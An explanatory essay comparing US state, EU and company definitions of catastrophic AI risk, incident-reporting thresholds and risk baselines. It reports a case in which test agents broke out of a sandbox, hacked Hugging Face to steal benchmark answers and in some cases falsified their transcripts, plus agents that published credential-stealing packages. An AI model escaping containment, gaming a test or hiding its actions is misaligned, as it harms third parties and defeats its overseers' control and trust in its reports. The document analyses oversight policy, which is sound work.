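A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its sponsor's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws it would override. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that the bill doesn't tie this preemption to the new federal duties, so if a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the state rules would stay overridden with nothing to replace them. In November 2026, Newsom's office was still complaining that Washington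 had failed to create any meaningful oversight of AI.

### Europe's definition has no body count

The EU's AI Act regulates "systemic risk", which it defines without giving a number of deaths or a sum of money. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models and able to spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

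The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, lists four risks that every signatory has to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offense; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI has signed it.

Under the European definition, a cyberattack can count whether or not a human supervises it, and harm to fundamental rights can count even if nobody dies and no property is lost. A company also can't dismiss a risk by estimating that it would cause only 40 deaths. But because the definition is so broad, someone still has to decide how large an effect on "society as a whole" must be to be significant, with little guidance from the text. Outsiders face the same difficulty with Anthropic's "plain meaning", but in Europe a regulator, and eventually the courts, can overrule the company's reading.

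### Lower thresholds for reporting

Both systems have a separate and mostly lower threshold for reporting events that have already happened. California calls such an event a "critical safety incident" and defines four kinds. One is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, for which the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion apply again. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model both count if they result in "death or bodily injury", so a single injury is enough.

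The last kind requires no injury. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The behavior must occur outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report need only give a date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public will see only anonymized totals in yearly reports that start in 2027.

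The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as anything that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes, as quoted in the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The outcomes are the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

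A single death can meet the European definition, even if the model led to it only indirectly. In California, a single death can be reportable only if it followed from a loss of control of the model or a theft of its weights. If a model's bad medical advice led to a patient's death, the European definition could cover it, but the developer would have nothing to report in California because nobody had lost control of the model or stolen its weights.

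### The Hugging Face breach under both laws

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. Its researchers had turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. Agents built on the models found an unknown flaw, got online, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. According to LawAI, there were about 1,200 agents, and 700 of them took part in the attack. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

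Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the event under the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small, which rules out three of the four kinds of incident. Yet few events seem closer to what these laws were meant to catch.

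That leaves deception, which has several conditions. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. LawAI later reported that some of them falsified their own transcripts, which makes deception much easier to argue. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because the test was designed to elicit hacking but not an attack on a real company.

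The hardest condition is that the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in AI capability increase risk to some degree, and that a breach with little damage is far less serious than mass casualties. But the agents carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three causes in California's own definition of catastrophic risk. If doing both doesn't demonstrate increased risk, the condition seems very hard to meet before a disaster. Still, a company's lawyer could defend either reading, which is a problem in a rule about when to tell the government.

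California's reporting duty may also not apply because it covers only frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. LawAI notes that public data doesn't confirm whether the unreleased model mainly responsible for the breach used that many.

Gluck's comparison lists "loss of property" among the results that make a loss of control reportable in California. The July 2025 draft had a similar phrase, but the enacted text doesn't. If the enacted text had kept the phrase, OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach, because its agents escaped and cost another company at least some money.

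The European rules lead to a different answer, although the Act itself, read literally, would not have required a report. Nobody died, Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, and there was no obvious breach of fundamental rights. That leaves serious harm to property, which in this context appears to mean physical objects.

But the European Commission's guidelines extend "serious incident" to serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, and the Code of Practice has a similar rule. LawAI argues that this includes attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, because the guidelines give "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out, as an example. Another question was whether the Act covers a model that OpenAI never meant to sell. That was easier to answer for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI released it on 9 July, while the incident was under way.

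OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office. It did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. Neither the guidelines nor the Code is legally binding, so a company can read them narrowly if it prefers. The RubyGems case suggests that the EU can't rely on receiving a report of the next incident.

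Arnold and Llerena argue that California's approach defeats its own purpose. Governments collect incident reports to find out whether risk has increased, but under SB 53 companies must establish that before they report. The objection is persuasive, particularly since the usual argument for a high threshold is the burden of compliance, which is light when a report can be a few sentences long.

LawAI recommends that California require companies to report observable events, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, even if no one is harmed. It would also have them report any death, serious injury or substantial property damage within the law's risk categories if a model materially contributed to it. A company would then have to report a single death from a chemical weapon made with a model's help, and the 50-person figure would no longer matter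 for reporting.

The state has moved in this direction, but for now the 2025 definitions still apply. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that in September 2026 Newsom ordered agencies to recommend ways to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The recommendations arrived on 18 November. The press release that announced them, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), calls for broader incident reporting, state safety standards, and the power to order an emergency shutdown. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that by 1 December four lawmakers had drafted bills and Newsom was planning another executive order. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised "full incident reporting".

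### Companies with two definitions

The largest developers now use two definitions of catastrophe, their own and the law's. OpenAI's governance framework uses the legal figures, but the company acknowledges that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently because that framework reflects its own evolving practices.

SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths, but OpenAI's document refers only to more than 50 "fatalities", even though it was written to comply with the law's definition. A chemical attack that killed 20 people and permanently injured 200 would exceed California's threshold but not OpenAI's figure. The difference is probably due to loose drafting, since OpenAI introduces the figure with the word "including" and promises elsewhere in the document to manage catastrophic risks as California defines them.

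OpenAI's governance framework also uses "systemic risk" to mean both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks, and gives 50 deaths or $1 billion as an example of what that includes. Those amounts come from California's law. The EU chose not to name an amount, but OpenAI also uses the framework to satisfy European rules. OpenAI follows the broader European approach to causes by including models that help malicious people carry out cyberattacks, which California's clause on cyberattacks leaves out.

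The two documents also have different legal weight. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the law, and California's attorney general can sue if it doesn't. OpenAI has designated its governance framework for this purpose. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, the state would have a harder case, and might have to argue that the company had made a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The state can therefore more easily enforce the governance framework, which defines catastrophic harm with the lower numbers.

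Anthropic separates the two more completely by keeping the statutory thresholds out of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so "catastrophic risk" can refer to very different events in different company documents. Anthropic's February rating of the danger of sabotage by its models used the plain meaning, so it doesn't show how likely the company thinks one of its models is to contribute to an incident with 51 victims.

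## What the numbers amount to in deaths, dollars and likelihood

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its threshold at "thousands of people" or "hundreds of billions of dollars", which plainly read means at least 2,000 people or $200 billion. SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, so OpenAI's is about 40 times as high in people and 200 times as high in dollars. An incident with 51 victims would exceed SB 53's number but fall far below OpenAI's.

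The two ratios differ because California's SB 53 and OpenAI's framework equate one death with different amounts of damage. SB 53 implies a rate of $20 million per death ($1 billion divided by 50), and OpenAI's framework implies $100 million ($200 billion divided by 2,000). Quite possibly nobody worked out either rate, but economists have a standard figure to compare them with.

### The value of a statistical life

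Governments often have to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost, which means comparing lives with money. Many use the "value of a statistical life", which reflects what people will pay to make their own death slightly less likely, not the price of any particular person. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to cut their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year, so the value of a statistical life is $14.2 million.

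The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses that use 2025 as their base year. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and it has grown because the department adjusts it for prices and real incomes.

| | SB 53 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
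|---|---|---|
| Threshold in people | 50 | 2,000 |
| Value of that many lives | $0.71 billion | $28.4 billion |
| Threshold in money | $1 billion | $200 billion |
| Deaths worth as much as the money threshold | About 70 | About 14,100 |

SB 53's casualty and property-damage thresholds match in dollar value about as closely as round numbers allow. In the July 2025 draft, which set the casualty threshold at 100 people, the two differed by a similar factor in the other direction.

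OpenAI's threshold in money is about seven times as high as its threshold in lives if "thousands" means 2,000 people, and still about three times as high if it means 5,000.

This matters because some kinds of attack mostly kill people and others mostly cause financial damage. A cyberattack that did $100 billion in damage and killed nobody would be as bad, on this scale, as 7,000 deaths. It would fall short of OpenAI's threshold, while an engineered pathogen that killed 2,000 people would meet it. OpenAI tracks cybersecurity despite this mismatch, but the mismatch could matter more if the company considered adding a category whose harms were almost entirely financial.

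OpenAI may have wanted a higher threshold for financial losses because a government can compensate people for lost property but can't bring anyone back to life. However, the standard figure of $14.2 million already reflects how much people want to avoid dying, so to defend the mismatch this way, OpenAI would have to argue that the figure is about seven times too low.

California's thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion won't always match, because the dollar figure is fixed and the value of a statistical life keeps rising. If that value keeps growing at about 3.5% a year, as it has for the past thirteen years, it will reach $20 million around 2035. Fifty deaths will then be valued at $1 billion, and after that the property threshold will be the lower of the two.

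### What the conversion leaves out

The method works best for small risks spread over many people, such as driving. It gives strange answers for very large disasters. Ten million deaths at $14.2 million each come to $142 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. No one could pay that sum, and it still omits what happens to a society that loses so many people at once.

Converting deaths to dollars also omits harms that involve neither deaths nor damage, such as a bloodless seizure of power. But it lets us add deaths and damage together, which SB 53 doesn't allow. For example, 45 deaths and $900 million in property damage fall below both of the law's thresholds, but together they come to about $1.5 billion.

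The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) sets out how to assign values to preventing injuries as well as deaths, but SB 53 and OpenAI's framework both count a sufficiently bad injury as equal to a death. If a serious injury is a tenth as bad as a death, 51 serious injuries come to about $72 million. Those injuries meet SB 53's threshold, whereas property damage has to be almost fourteen times as large to meet it.

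Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use the conversion but are wary of it. Their paper, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, proposes common minimum thresholds for all developers and measures the harm from cyberattacks in dollars. For biological attacks, they prefer to count casualties and compare the total directly with SB 53's threshold of 50 people, because converting casualties to dollars would add a number that people could dispute.

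### Damage, loss and injury

OpenAI and California also measure different things, which the ratios of 40 and 200 don't account for. OpenAI's "economic damage" includes lost business, which SB 53 mostly leaves out, so a cyberattack that cost companies $300 billion in trade but destroyed very little would meet OpenAI's threshold and might well fall below California's.

OpenAI's governance framework uses another phrase, "property damages or losses". Read alongside the statute, "losses" probably means lost property, though a broad reading could include lost business.

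The injuries that count also differ, with OpenAI requiring "grave" injury and California "serious" injury. "Grave" sounds worse, but neither text defines its term. A badly broken leg is serious, though few people would call it grave. If an attack kills some people and injures many more, the choice of word could decide whether the total reaches the threshold.

Neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's footnote makes clear whether psychological injury counts. SB 53's rules for reporting a loss of control refer to "death or bodily injury", but its definition of catastrophic risk refers to "serious injury", without "bodily". A lawyer could argue that the omission was deliberate, so severe mental harm counts toward the 50, or that the listed causes, which include weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime, suggest physical harm.

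### Past disasters as yardsticks

The five real events in the table help show how large these amounts are. None involved a frontier model, so the comparison is only about size and ignores the causes that SB 53 requires.

| Event | Approximate loss | More than 50 people or $1 billion in property (SB 53) | Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars (OpenAI) | Comparable to COVID-19 (Anthropic, for new weapons) |
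|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital trading error, 2012 | Over $460 million | No | No | No |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $2 billion or more in the UK alone | Doubtful, since much of the loss was lost business | No | No |
| NotPetya cyberattack, 2017 | About $10 billion | Probably, if erased data counts as property | No | No |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Nearly 3,000 deaths | Yes | Yes | No |
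| COVID-19 | Millions of deaths | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The figures for Knight Capital and CrowdStrike come from *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). In that paper, six reviewers examine Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. Knight Capital, a trading firm, installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. CrowdStrike, a security company, released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

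The CrowdStrike outage was far below OpenAI's threshold. The UK produces about 3% of the world's output, so if every country had lost as much as the UK relative to its output, the total would have been around $65 billion. That is a third of $200 billion, and the estimate is probably far too high.

People often describe NotPetya, malware that erased data at companies around the world, as the most expensive cyberattack in history. A widely quoted White House estimate puts the damage at about $10 billion, so a cyberattack would have to be about twenty times as costly to meet OpenAI's definition through economic damage alone. No cyberattack seems to have caused that much damage, although a single terrorist attack has killed as many people as the definition requires.

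The reviewers defined severe harm for their review as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They cited the Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures to show that an ordinary mistake can cause such harm without any stealth. Knight Capital's loss, however, was less than half the $1 billion threshold. CrowdStrike is enough to support their argument, but the error shows how easily people call a harm severe without checking it against a number.

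### Severity scales in other fields

The reviewers needed their own definition because Google DeepMind hadn't provided one. The company has described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and deliberately leaves the exact threshold open. It counts an existential catastrophe as severe but not a self-driving car crash, because fatal crashes happen regularly, and says society should decide about everything in between. The reviewers accept that society has no consensus, but argue that the developer must then say what scale of harm it means, because otherwise nobody can check a claim of safety.

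Their definition comes partly from the UK's National Protective Security Authority, which advises on threats such as terrorism and sabotage. The reviewers report that the Authority's scale rates an incident "severe" if it kills 101 to 1,000 people, causes thousands of casualties, or costs billions of pounds. At $14.2 million per life, 101 to 1,000 deaths come to between $1.4 billion and $14.2 billion, so the scale's death and cost criteria match too.

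Under the American law, SB 53, a serious injury counts the same as a death. On the British scale, it takes thousands of casualties to reach the band that 101 deaths would reach, which implies that a death is perhaps twenty times as bad as a typical casualty. Some of this difference may come from the wording, since "casualties" can include people with minor injuries.

SB 53's death threshold is about half the lower limit of the UK's severe band, while OpenAI's is about twice the upper limit. British security officials would rate an attack that killed 800 people as severe, and California law would class it as catastrophic, but it would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

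The US aircraft standard concerns failures that would prevent a single aircraft's "continued safe flight and landing". If a crash killed all 200 people on board an airliner, the death toll would be four times SB 53's threshold.

Researchers who study global catastrophes use much higher figures. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives "several million fatalities" as an example of catastrophic harm, along with severe disruption to the global social and political order. This is close to the scale of harm that Anthropic's current policy seems to refer to, and the death toll is tens of thousands of times SB 53's number.

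### Severity without likelihood

None of these scales includes probability. The standard way to include it is to calculate expected harm by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results.

Suppose one model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected harm is 10 deaths. OpenAI's framework covers this risk, and so does SB 53 if the chance counts as "material" and the attack has one of the causes the law lists. A second model is certain to cause an incident that kills 40 people, so its expected harm is four times as high, but neither the framework nor the law covers it.

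There are some good reasons to treat one large disaster differently from many smaller accidents. Ten thousand deaths at once can overwhelm hospitals and governments in a way that 10,000 separate deaths don't, and ordinary law already deals with accidents that kill 40 people. Many regulators set a separate limit for events that kill a group of people, so they seem to think the size of a single disaster matters in itself.

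But a severity threshold can only determine which risks a developer has to examine, not which ones are acceptable. If the chance of the 10,000-death attack were one in a billion, the expected harm would be 0.00001 deaths, and the attack would still be over the threshold. To decide whether to release a model that poses a risk of severe harm, a developer needs to know how likely the harm is as well as how many people it could kill.

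Safety engineers define risk by both the probability and the severity of harm to people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites an international guide for writing safety standards that uses this definition. The phrase "thousands of deaths" gives the severity but not the probability.

### Curves of frequency against deaths

Other industries limit how likely a harm of a given severity may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) surveys these limits and discusses whether AI developers should adopt them. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

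Some industries use two limits. For a UK nuclear plant, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators in many industries must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Critics find this rule vague, and some think it leads to too much caution.

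Regulators often compare accidents of different sizes on an F/N diagram, a graph with the number of deaths (N) along the bottom and the yearly frequency of accidents that deadly (F) up the side. They draw a line that slopes down to the right, because deadlier accidents must be rarer to be acceptable. Any risk above the line is too high.

The slope shows how much worse the regulator considers a large disaster than a small one. A regulator might allow accidents with 10 deaths once in 1,000 years. If it cares only about expected deaths, it would allow accidents with 1,000 deaths once in 100,000 years, since both average 0.01 deaths a year. If it especially fears large disasters, it might allow accidents with 1,000 deaths only once in 10 million years.

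On the same graph, a severity threshold is a vertical line. SB 53's is just to the right of 50 deaths, and OpenAI's is at about 2,000. Frequency doesn't affect scope, so everything to the right of the line is included and everything to the left is excluded, even if it happens every week.

Regulators disagree widely about where the sloping line should be. British rules for transporting dangerous substances treat a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths as unacceptable. Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels set that limit at one in a billion, which is 100,000 times as strict. Most regulators appear to have copied their limits from another industry or country, and few have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. AI developers can therefore borrow the method, but regulators haven't agreed on a limit for them to use.

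They would also have to settle some questions that are easier for a power plant or a rocket:

- **How many dangers does one limit cover?** US regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000, which is roughly the sum. A developer that set a limit for biology and another for cyberattacks would need to make each stricter than a limit for both.
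- **Over what period?** A year would suit a company's planning, but someone might need several years to build a biological weapon with a model's help.
- **Compared with what?** Cyberattacks would happen without AI, so it makes sense to measure the increase. Koessler and colleagues want this in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. It's less clear whether the baseline should include competitors' models. If it did, each company could justify its own recklessness by pointing to everyone else's.

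### Why developers still rely on capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle, because these thresholds directly concern the harm that society cares about. A limit in expected deaths would let a company compare biological risks with cybersecurity risks and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. It would also commit the company in advance, before a model is ready to sell and the company is strongly tempted to decide that whatever risk it poses is acceptable.

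For now, though, they recommend that developers base decisions mainly on capability thresholds, because nobody can estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst outcomes are rare by nature. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might want to misuse them.

Anterola and colleagues show how hard it is to estimate expected harm. They calculate the expected annual harm from one type of attack as *N* × *P* × *h*, where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm from a success. They divide a biological attack into six stages, from choosing a pathogen to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage to get *P*.

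In such a calculation, small disagreements about each stage produce large differences in the result. If one expert thinks each of the six stages has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack has a 1.6% chance. An expert who puts each stage at 30% gets 0.07%, about twenty times lower. Existing tests of AI models do little to resolve this, since most measure help with planning and some of the laboratory work. No agreed tests exist for help with turning a pathogen into a stable weapon or spreading it. The researchers concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a number for biology.

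A capability threshold avoids most of this arithmetic. For the Critical cybersecurity rating that OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed in September 2026, the company only had to test what the model could do, not estimate how many criminals would try to misuse it or how much damage they would do.

Risk thresholds also give companies a reason to produce low estimates, and the estimates are uncertain enough to make this easy. One remedy is to ask a different assessor about each stage of an attack, so that no single person can steer the final number.

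These objections count strongly against making release decisions depend on a single estimate, but much less against estimating the risk at all. A company that releases a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not it writes the number down. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose that developers first choose a limit on risk, then model how harm could occur, and use the result to help decide where to set capability thresholds. They observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and seldom asked how likely that was. Neglecting likelihood can make thresholds too strict as well as too lax.

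Some developers have since adopted the vocabulary. In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind set its cybersecurity threshold at the point where a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks "for additional expected harm at severe scale". This includes neither an amount nor a probability, although it is worded like a risk threshold. OpenAI also mentions probability in its governance framework, but its risk tiers describe only what a model can do.

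An estimate of expected harm would have been useful for judging Astra's monitoring. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new system for detecting dangerous activity adds roughly 20% to computing costs, and that the company made it mandatory for training its most capable models. British rules would require a nuclear operator to compare such a cost with the harm the safety measure was likely to prevent. OpenAI has published the cost but no estimate of the expected harm, so outsiders can't tell whether 20% is too much or far too little.

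## Conditions other than size: novelty, speed and measurability

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not include nuclear weapons among its Tracked Categories, even though a nuclear explosion in a large city would kill far more people than its definition of severe harm requires. OpenAI explains that people who want a bomb face physical barriers, such as the need for fissile material, and that it can't fully study the risk because much of the essential knowledge is classified. Neither reason concerns how many people would die. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, also leaves out nuclear weapons for now, because would-be bomb makers lack materials more than expert advice.

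In both frameworks, size is only one of several conditions, and a risk has to meet all of them.

### OpenAI's five conditions and Meta's four

Meta published its four conditions in February 2025. OpenAI adopted a similar set two months later, added a condition about measurement, and credited Meta in a footnote.

| Condition | OpenAI, April 2025 (current) | Meta, April 2026 (current) |
|---|---|---|
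| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to the harm | The same, with at least one scenario along the path that testers can simulate |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for the harm | No separate condition |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" effects |
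| Net new | Existing tools (for example, those of 2021) could not produce the outcome at that scale, for those people or at that cost | The same, with no date; existing tools exclude general-purpose AI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Once the outcome occurs, people feel the harm immediately, or no feasible measure can prevent it | The same |

A risk can be plausible without precedent. Nobody has started a pandemic with AI's help, but the risk counts as plausible because biologists can describe the steps. The plausibility condition excludes harms that nobody has thought of and harms that pass through too many people and institutions to trace back to a model.

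How much it excludes therefore depends on how hard a company looks for new risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers on 65 criteria and found that most got close to zero for commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Meta, however, promises in its current framework to hold periodic workshops with experts to look for new catastrophic outcomes.

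The measurability condition excludes several risks that OpenAI takes seriously. OpenAI has a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet all five conditions. The list includes nuclear and radiological weapons, carrying out long tasks without human direction, self-replication, deliberate underperformance on tests, and undermining safeguards. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these areas but sets no High or Critical thresholds.

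Requiring a test is reasonable, because developers can't use a threshold to decide when to act if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. But whether a risk can be measured depends on the state of the science, which has little to do with how dangerous the risk is. The requirement also creates a bad incentive, because a company that never works out how to test for a risk never has to track it. OpenAI's promise to do the research helps, but it has no deadline.

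Meta also requires a scenario that testers can simulate, which has a similar effect. It lists some risks, including nuclear weapons, as "emerging" because it considers the available tests too undeveloped.

The condition on speed excludes only harms that are both gradual and fixable. Time before the outcome occurs doesn't count, so a weapon that takes three years to build can still qualify. An epidemic takes months to spread, but it can meet the condition because doctors may have no way to stop it.

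This condition exists because preparing in advance takes a lot of resources and is most worthwhile when there won't be a chance to react later. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, describes the five conditions as a way to find risks that the company should prioritize preparing for. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly justifies special rules for some risks partly because their effects could be "instantaneous or potentially irreversible once triggered".

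Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms may fail its conditions because they "unfold gradually" or are partly fixable, and says it deals with them through other processes. But it doesn't apply the condition very strictly. For example, it tracks large-scale fraud in which AI picks victims, gains their trust and moves the money, even though those losses mount up one victim at a time and banks can sometimes recover part of them.

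### The baseline for "net new"

State laboratories could make biological weapons long before chatbots existed, but a novice making one might be new. Both companies' wording covers the novice's case because the test is whether the same people could have caused the same harm before.

The wording also covers cost, which makes the condition easy to meet. For example, AI could let criminals run their existing scams for a tenth of the money, and that would count as new. Read literally, the condition excludes only harms that the same people could already cause at the same scale and cost.

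Defining "before" is harder. Suppose researchers give novices a laboratory task, and 2% succeed with the tools of 2021. Suppose also that a developer releases three models, each a little more helpful than the last, and considers a rise of ten percentage points in the success rate meaningful.

| Tools available | Novices who succeed | Rise over the previous row | Rise over 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
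| Tools of 2021 | 2% | – | – |
| Model A | 8% | 6 points | 6 points |
| Model B | 14% | 6 points | 12 points |
| Model C | 20% | 6 points | 18 points |

Compared with a 2021 baseline, Model B crosses the threshold and Model C is well past it. If the developer instead compares each model with the one before, no model crosses the threshold, even though novices have become ten times as likely to succeed. The harm attributed to each new model shrinks because the baseline already includes what earlier models contributed.

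OpenAI avoids this in biology by using 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, as the baseline. Its general condition mentions 2021 only as an example, but the High threshold for biology specifies it. For AI self-improvement, a model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

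Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, measures the extra harm from misuse against a world without generative AI. The 2026 version of Meta's condition similarly excludes general-purpose AI from the baseline, whereas the 2025 version compared a model with "existing tools and resources", which by then included capable chatbots.

However, Meta's new framework uses a different baseline for its experiments. In an "uplift study", one group attempts a task with the new model and a control group attempts it with textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". In the example above, such a study of Model C would show a rise of 6 points, while the comparison in Meta's own condition would show a rise closer to 18. A reader who saw only the study would think the model added little.

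A fixed baseline has disadvantages too. Almost every new model will eventually exceed it, and researchers will struggle to recreate the conditions of 2021 as AI-written advice spreads across the web. It also can't show whether withholding a particular model would do any good. If a rival has already released an equally capable model without safeguards, a terrorist can use that one instead.

A developer making that decision needs to know the marginal risk, which is the risk its model adds to what is already available. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must still keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's. Google also considers what other public models can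 do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Suppose two companies each release a model that would raise the novices' success rate from 2% to 20%. Each can correctly say that its own model adds nothing because the other's is available, even though together the companies have caused the whole increase.

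OpenAI's rule limits the damage, because a company that always stays above the weakest competitor can't become the weakest itself. But the least careful developer still determines how far everyone else may go. It seems best to use the fixed baseline to decide whether a risk exists, and marginal risk only to decide what one company should do about it. OpenAI's and Google's frameworks roughly follow this division. The danger is that a company will use a small marginal risk as evidence that there was never much risk.

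### Persuasion, removed and partly restored

OpenAI tracked persuasion from 2023 and tested models for it before release. In April 2025 it stopped.

OpenAI said it excluded persuasion risks because they "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and because many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it was enforcing its own usage rules and supporting state laws on labeling the origin of AI content.

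OpenAI did not say which of its conditions persuasion failed to meet. It's easy to describe a plausible way for a persuasive model to swing an election, and OpenAI had already been testing models for persuasion, which suggests that the risk is measurable. A model that can hold a million tailored conversations at once makes propaganda much cheaper, which should be enough to count as "net new" even though propaganda itself is old.

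The remaining conditions are size and speed. OpenAI's explanation refers to its definition of severe harm, and a manipulated election is hard to express in deaths or dollars. The harm may also be fixable, because voters can usually remove a bad government at the next election, but not if the winner stops holding fair elections.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that detects manipulated media, called the downgrade a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as their systems were getting closer to posing them. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, objected that persuasion could be extremely dangerous to particular people, such as children.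 A threshold of thousands of deaths is poorly suited to capturing that concern.

An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, defended the change, telling Fortune that the company could reasonably handle malicious persuasion through its terms of service. He thought the risk was hard to test before release and vaguer than the risk of a chemical or biological attack.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but denied that this excused OpenAI. He pointed to the company's Critical level from 2023, which described a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their interests. Such a model could presumably talk a laboratory worker into releasing a pathogen, so it is hard to see how the harm it could cause would fall short of severe. This is a strong argument for keeping the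 Critical level but a weaker one for keeping the High level, which concerned elections. He also consulted o3, one of OpenAI's own models. Its response was that the company's reasoning was "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and that persuasion should be at least a Research Category.

Persuasion soon reappeared as a risk category under the name "harmful manipulation". In the spring of 2025, some members of the European Parliament complained that the draft EU Code of Practice had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation.

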